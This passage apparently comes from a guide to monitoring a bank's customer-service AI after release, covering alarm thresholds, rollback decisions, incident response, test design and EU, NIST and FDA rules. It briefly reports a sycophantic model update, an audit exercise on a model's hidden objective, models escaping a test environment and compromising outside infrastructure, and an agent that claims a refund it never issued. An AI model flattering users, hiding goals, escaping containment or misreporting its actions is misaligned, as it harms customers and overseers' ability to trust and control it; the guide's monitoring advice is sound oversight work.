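Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. A 5% level is only a convention, and a better threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm and a missed fault would be.

Suppose a fault is present on 1% of days and raises a measure by three standard deviations. A false alarm costs $1,000 in staff time. The bank is choosing between two alarm limits:

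| Alarm limit | False alarm on a normal day | Fault missed that day | Daily cost if a miss costs $2,000 | Daily cost if a miss costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 16% | $26 | $102 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 50% | $11 | $251 |

The lower limit is better only for a serious fault, so the bank should use a more sensitive alarm for unfiled disputes than for clumsy wording, and accept more false alarms.

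### Deciding whether to roll back the search update

A week after the bank updates its search software, the judge raises an alarm, complaints rise and customer retention stays flat. To combine these signals, the bank starts with how often its updates cause a regression. Suppose 10 of its last 200 updates did. The prior probability that this update caused one is then 5%, or odds of 5:95.

Each signal then has a likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears after a bad update divided by how often it appears after a good one. The judge raised an alarm after 60% of the bad updates and 15% of the good ones, so its ratio is 4. Complaints rose after 50% and 10%, a ratio of 5. Retention was flat after 80% and 89%, a ratio of 0.9. If the signals are independent once the bank knows whether an update was good or bad, it can multiply the ratios:

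odds of a regression = (5 × 4 × 5 × 0.9) : 95 = 90 : 95

The probability is 90 ÷ 185, or 49%. The judge's alarm alone raises it from 5% to 17%, and the increase in complaints then raises it to 51%. Flat retention lowers it by less than three points, because retention rarely moves within a week even after a bad update.

The first two signals may not be independent. A news story about bank fees could bring in angry customers, who complain more and whose conversations the judge marks down. The judge also reads customers' complaints, so more complaints could lead it to flag more conversations. The bank should therefore ask how much the rise in complaints adds once it knows about the judge's alarm. Suppose that, among updates with a judge alarm, complaints rose after 60% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. The ratio for complaints is then 1.5 instead of 5, and the probability of a regression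 is only 22%:

| Likelihood ratio for complaints, given the judge's alarm | Probability of a regression | A rollback is worthwhile if a miss costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent) | 49% | 1.1 times as much as a needless rollback |
| 2.5 | 32% | 2.1 times as much |
| 1.5 | 22% | 3.5 times as much |
| 1 (complaints add nothing) | 16% | 5.3 times as much |

The last column comes from comparing the expected costs. The bank should roll back when:

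probability of a regression > cost of a needless rollback ÷ (cost of a needless rollback + cost of a miss)

Suppose a needless rollback would cost $5,000 in staff time and lost improvements, and leaving a real fault in place for another week would cost $20,000 in refunds, calls and lost customers. The threshold for a rollback is 5,000 ÷ 25,000, or 20%. A 49% probability of a real fault is well above the threshold and 22% is just above it, so either justifies a rollback. If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 80%, and the bank should leave the update in place while it investigates.

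The 49% is rough because the judge's 60% comes from only 10 bad updates. The 95% confidence interval for that 60% runs from 26% to 88%, which would put the probability of a regression between 29% and 58%. That whole range is above 20%, so a more precise estimate of the judge's share wouldn't change the decision.

A quick test might change that decision, however. Suppose the bank can run its fee questions through the old and new search software in an hour, and the test would detect 90% of real regressions and give a false alarm 5% of the time. A bad result would raise the probability of a real regression from 49% to 94%, and a clean one would lower it to 9%. Waiting an hour costs about $120 even if the fault is real, so the test is worth running first. The bank should roll back if the test finds the fault, and otherwise keep the update but monitor it. It should roll back at once if nobody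 can run the test that day, or if the suspected fault is a dangerous reply to someone who mentions suicide, because an hour's delay in that case could do far more harm than a $120 loss.

### When expert unease should outweigh good numbers

Sometimes every figure looks good, but an experienced tester thinks something is wrong. OpenAI overruled such testers when it launched the GPT-4o update. The case for listening to them is that figures cover only what somebody thought to measure, while a person reading conversations can notice a new kind of fault.

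Anthropic says that it doesn't take test scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. A researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". After corrections to the test and a less restrictive set-up, the model scored 95%. Here, someone doubted a low score and found that it was wrong, but a faulty grader can also make a bad system look good.

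The case against is that people are poor judges of what will work. Kohavi and colleagues place personal opinion, including expert opinion, at the bottom of their hierarchy of evidence, well below randomised experiments. One of their examples is an idea for Bing's advert headlines that sat in a backlog for more than six months before someone tried it. The stories people remember are also biased, because a tester's ignored warning becomes famous if the product fails, but few people write about the warnings that came before harmless launches.

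The Bing example is about predicting whether an idea will succeed, not noticing a fault in existing answers, so it is weaker evidence against trusting testers than against trusting executives with strong opinions about a new feature.

The bank can measure how reliable its testers' warnings are by recording each one and what happened later. Suppose testers object to 70% of bad updates. If they also object to 30% of good ones, an objection raises the probability that an update is bad from 5% to 11%. If they object to only 5% of good ones, the probability rises to 42%. The bank should ask for these judgements before the testers see the figures or talk to each other, so that each judgement is separate evidence.

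Good numbers should usually outweigh a tester's worry when they measure exactly what the tester is worried about. If a tester feels that answers have become slower, but reliable timing records for all customers show no change, the records are better evidence. But if the worry is that the assistant has started to flatter people, a rise in ratings doesn't show that it hasn't. The worry should then outweigh the ratings if the tester can point to specific conversations and the possible harm is serious.

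Even then, the warning should delay the release rather than cancel it. The bank could give the tester two days to collect examples and turn them into a test with clear pass marks. If other reviewers don't recognise the problem and the test finds no difference from the old version, the release can go ahead. A tester's unease should carry more weight than a tester's enthusiasm, because a mistaken warning delays the release by two days, while a mistaken launch can harm customers before anyone notices.

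## Responding to an alarm and answering for the decision

After release, an alarm is useful only if the bank knows what to do next. At NIST's workshops, Rao and colleagues report, one participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A basic plan has six steps, each with an owner and a record:

| Step | Owner | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the fault | Monitoring team | The conversations it read, including harmless ones, and the time of the alarm |
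| Grade the severity | Monitoring team, with a risk officer for the worst cases | The grade, the reasons and any disagreement |
| Contain the fault | Engineer on duty | A copy of the faulty version, and the time the change reached each server |
| Find the cause | Product team | Each explanation it tested, and the result |
| Tell those affected | Customer service, with the legal team | Who got the wrong answer, and what the bank told and paid them |
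| Add a permanent test | Product team, with the monitoring team's approval | The complaint, and the test's results on the faulty and repaired versions |

### From the alarm to the refund

Someone should read raw conversations first, because a changed judge or a tracking error can set off an alarm even when the system is working properly. After the search update, a reviewer could read the 12 complaints about the overdraft deadline and 50 random conversations on the same subject, checking each answer against the fee schedule. The random conversations help show whether the error also affected people who didn't complain. Engineers should immediately copy the current prompt, search software and help pages, because a rollback could destroy the evidence.

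A fault's severity depends on how badly it can hurt one person, whether the bank can undo the harm, and how many people it may affect. The bank could call a fault critical if it might cause death, serious injury or unlawful discrimination. One credible case would then be enough to switch the feature off, even before anyone knows the cause. A wrong fee is serious, but the bank can repay it, so containing the fault the same day is reasonable. A fix for clumsy wording can wait for the next release.

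A full rollback is the simplest way to contain a fault, but it's a poor choice if the update also fixed a security flaw or if the old version has the same problem. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, it returned to a version that was also sycophantic. In either case, the bank could make a narrower change, such as passing all questions about deadlines to staff. It should then rerun the failed questions on every server, because a fix may not reach them all at once. Anthropic's routing fix took 12 days to reach all of its own platforms.

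To find the cause, the bank needs logs of the pages the search returned for each reply and of the server and software versions. One barrier to monitoring, according to Rao and colleagues, is that logs are scattered across different systems. The bank's records would show that every reply with the midnight deadline drew on one archived page. Engineers can remove that page from the saved copy, rerun the questions, and then put the page back. If the error disappears and then returns, they have found the immediate cause. They still have to work out why the update passed its tests.

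The 12 customers who complained are probably a small share of those affected. Suppose the bank finds in its logs that the assistant gave 300 people the midnight deadline, and that 90 of them deposited money too late and paid a $30 fee. Refunding all 90 would cost $2,700. If the bank refunded only the people who complained, it would keep most of the money it had wrongly taken. It should also send the right deadline to the other 210, who might rely on the wrong one next month.

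### One complaint becomes a test

Suppose one of the complaints reads: "Your chat said I had until midnight. I paid in at 9 and you still charged me $30." When a team turns complaints into tests, Anthropic recommends starting with the failures that affect users most. Two experts should be able to judge the result independently and reach the same verdict. "Gives helpful information about fees" is too vague for that. A better test would be:

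| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Set-up | The live search software, with the archived page still in its collection, and a customer whose card payment has overdrawn a standard account |
| Question | "If I put money in tonight, will I still get a fee?", in 20 wordings taken from real chats |
| Pass | Gives the deadline in the current fee schedule |
| Fail | Gives another deadline or none, or says that a later deposit will avoid the fee |
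| Reference answer | "Deposit the money by 6 p.m. today to avoid the fee." |
| Contrasting case | The same question about the student account, which has different terms |

The grader should look up the deadline in the fee schedule, so the answer key changes when the rule does. It should accept "18:00" as well as "6 p.m." Running the reference answer through the grader checks that a correct reply can pass.

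The team should then run the test on the saved faulty version, which should fail, and on the repaired one, which should pass. If the faulty version gives the wrong deadline only 5% of the time, the team should ask each of the 20 questions three times instead of once. If the errors are independent, this cuts the chance of missing the fault from 36% to about 5%.

The bank could write a second test from the complaint, in which the customer asks for the fee back. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks the company's records as well as the conversation. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The records must also show that the refund went through, so an agent that says a refund is on its way without issuing one would fail. The bank could use the same checks with a limit of $30.

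If a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is probably broken. An answer marked as a failure can also be better than the expected one. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's writers had planned.

### Who judges the harm

The product team knows the assistant best, so it should make the repair. But if the team's bonuses depend on how many chats end without being passed to a human, it has a reason to call a fault minor. Participants in NIST's workshops described a "move fast and break things" mindset even where mistakes have serious consequences, and said that companies lacked incentives to report incidents. One said that nobody will build monitoring as an extra feature unless customers will pay for it.

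Rao and colleagues also recorded complaints about administrative burden. One participant said that an organisation could take months to approve even studies exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. A bank that responds to weak incentives by requiring more signatures could end up with less monitoring. It could instead approve routine investigations in advance, for example by letting the monitoring team read up to 500 conversations after any alarm.

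The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should divide these duties under an EU code. The code separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It doesn't bind the bank, but the bank could copy the division by having a board committee oversee the risk, the head of the product own it, the monitoring team measure it, and internal auditors check everyone's work. The code also calls for giving these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Access to information matters a great deal because a monitoring team that has to ask the product team for logs isn't independent.

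There is little direct evidence from AI companies on which safeguards work, but other industries have tried similar ones.

**A separate right to block a launch.** *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) found that US banking groups with stronger, more independent risk management before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may have chosen stronger risk managers, so the managers may not explain all of the difference. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers could raise concerns but could not block a launch, and the company has since said that behaviour problems can block one. However, someone who is blamed for harmful launches but not for delays may block too many launches. To limit this, the bank could require written reasons for each block and a date for a new decision.

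**Limits written down in advance.** *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over those years, but such a large fall suggests that the freedom to choose an outcome afterwards had made earlier treatments look better than they were. Writing limits down takes almost no effort, though they cover only the harms that somebody foresaw.

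**Outside access** has the strongest evidence, because it comes from a randomised experiment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. So an outside audit may achieve little if the product team picks the auditor.

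Outsiders also need the right data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and the one team without that data failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but the result is plausible. Companies have reasons to refuse such access, including trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits.

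The bank should start with written limits and give someone outside the product team the power to enforce them. An auditor chosen by the board could check a sample of the decisions once a year, including those about faults the bank graded as minor.

### What the rules required in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places the main monitoring duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

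The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. Deaths and some other cases have shorter limits. A customer's complaint could therefore start the reporting period, so the bank needs to record when it arrived. The draft form in the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for the date of the incident, the time someone detected it and the date the company realised it had to report it.

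The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of their requirements. These rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which formally began to apply on August 2, 2026. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, therefore lists both articles as in force for AI in regulated products.

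The two articles probably have little practical effect yet. They cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. The amended Act also exempts most systems that reach the market before the postponed dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A court could read the text differently, but the timing of the official guidance fits this interpretation. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, puts the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans in September 2027, three months before the first postponed date.

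A system that assesses people's credit is high-risk, but an assistant that answers questions about fees probably is not. According to *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, even high-risk AI in financial services requires an extra report only when an incident involves fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals. Giving a customer the wrong overdraft deadline would not qualify.

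Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says their incident reports should include related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

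NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US framework published in 2023, calls on organisations to let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and to build this feedback into their evaluation metrics. Its advice on monitoring after release also covers user input, incident response and switching a system off.

The FDA's binding rules for medical devices cover those that use AI. Manufacturers must keep records of complaints and report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days of learning of them. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. These rules are better at catching single events than a gradual loss of accuracy. In January 2025, the agency issued draft guidance recommending that developers plan how to monitor their AI devices' performance. That September, it asked for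 public comment on how to measure performance in real use, but the request created no new duties.

The three sets of rules treat feedback and business results differently:

| | Does user feedback count as evidence? | Do business results count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Yes, if it bears on performance or reveals an incident, though the articles don't single it out | Only as a clue, for example if a rise in refunds leads to the discovery of a harm |
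| NIST framework | Yes, explicitly | They help to define a system's purpose, benefits and costs, but don't show that it is safe |
| FDA device rules | Yes, and a complaint can trigger a report | Harm to patients counts, while sales and savings don't |

A bank that monitored only retention and cost would therefore have little to show under any of them.

### Privacy and consent

An operator with a duty to monitor must still limit the data it keeps. The amended AI Act states that EU data protection law still applies to personal data processed under it. The bank therefore needs a legal basis for storing conversations, a stated purpose and a time limit. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, the relevant one may be gone by the time a customer finds a fee on a monthly statement and complains a week later. It could keep all conversations for 90 days, and those linked to an open case until the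 case closes. The permanent test doesn't need any personal details.

Removing names from an incident report does not always protect users' identities. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the report's timestamps and details could help outsiders identify a user. They also note that companies may be legally unable to share activity logs without consent, or may have promised business customers not to share them. These restrictions make outside audits harder. The bank could let an auditor examine records on the bank's premises and take away findings but no conversations.

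Some checks need especially sensitive data. For example, the bank has to know or estimate customers' ethnicity to learn whether wrong answers mainly affect one ethnic group. The European Union now allows operators to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct harmful bias. The operator must first establish that artificial or anonymous data wouldn't work. It must also restrict access, pass the data to nobody else and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

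Experiments can also draw objections because they change what happens to people. For one week in 2012, researchers altered the emotional content of the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users without asking them first. When the study appeared in 2014, many people objected, and the journal that had published it expressed concern that users had not given informed consent or had a chance to opt out. The measured effects were tiny, which suggests that people objected mainly to how Facebook had treated its users.

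Defenders of A/B tests can argue that releasing an untested version to everyone exposes more people to risk and teaches the operator less. This argument holds when the bank doesn't know which version is better and the possible harm is small, as with two wordings of a correct deadline. A general notice and a way to opt out should then be enough, subject to local law. The argument fails if the bank already suspects that one version is harmful, for example to customers who mention suicide. The bank can instead test that version on written cases and have clinicians judge the replies.
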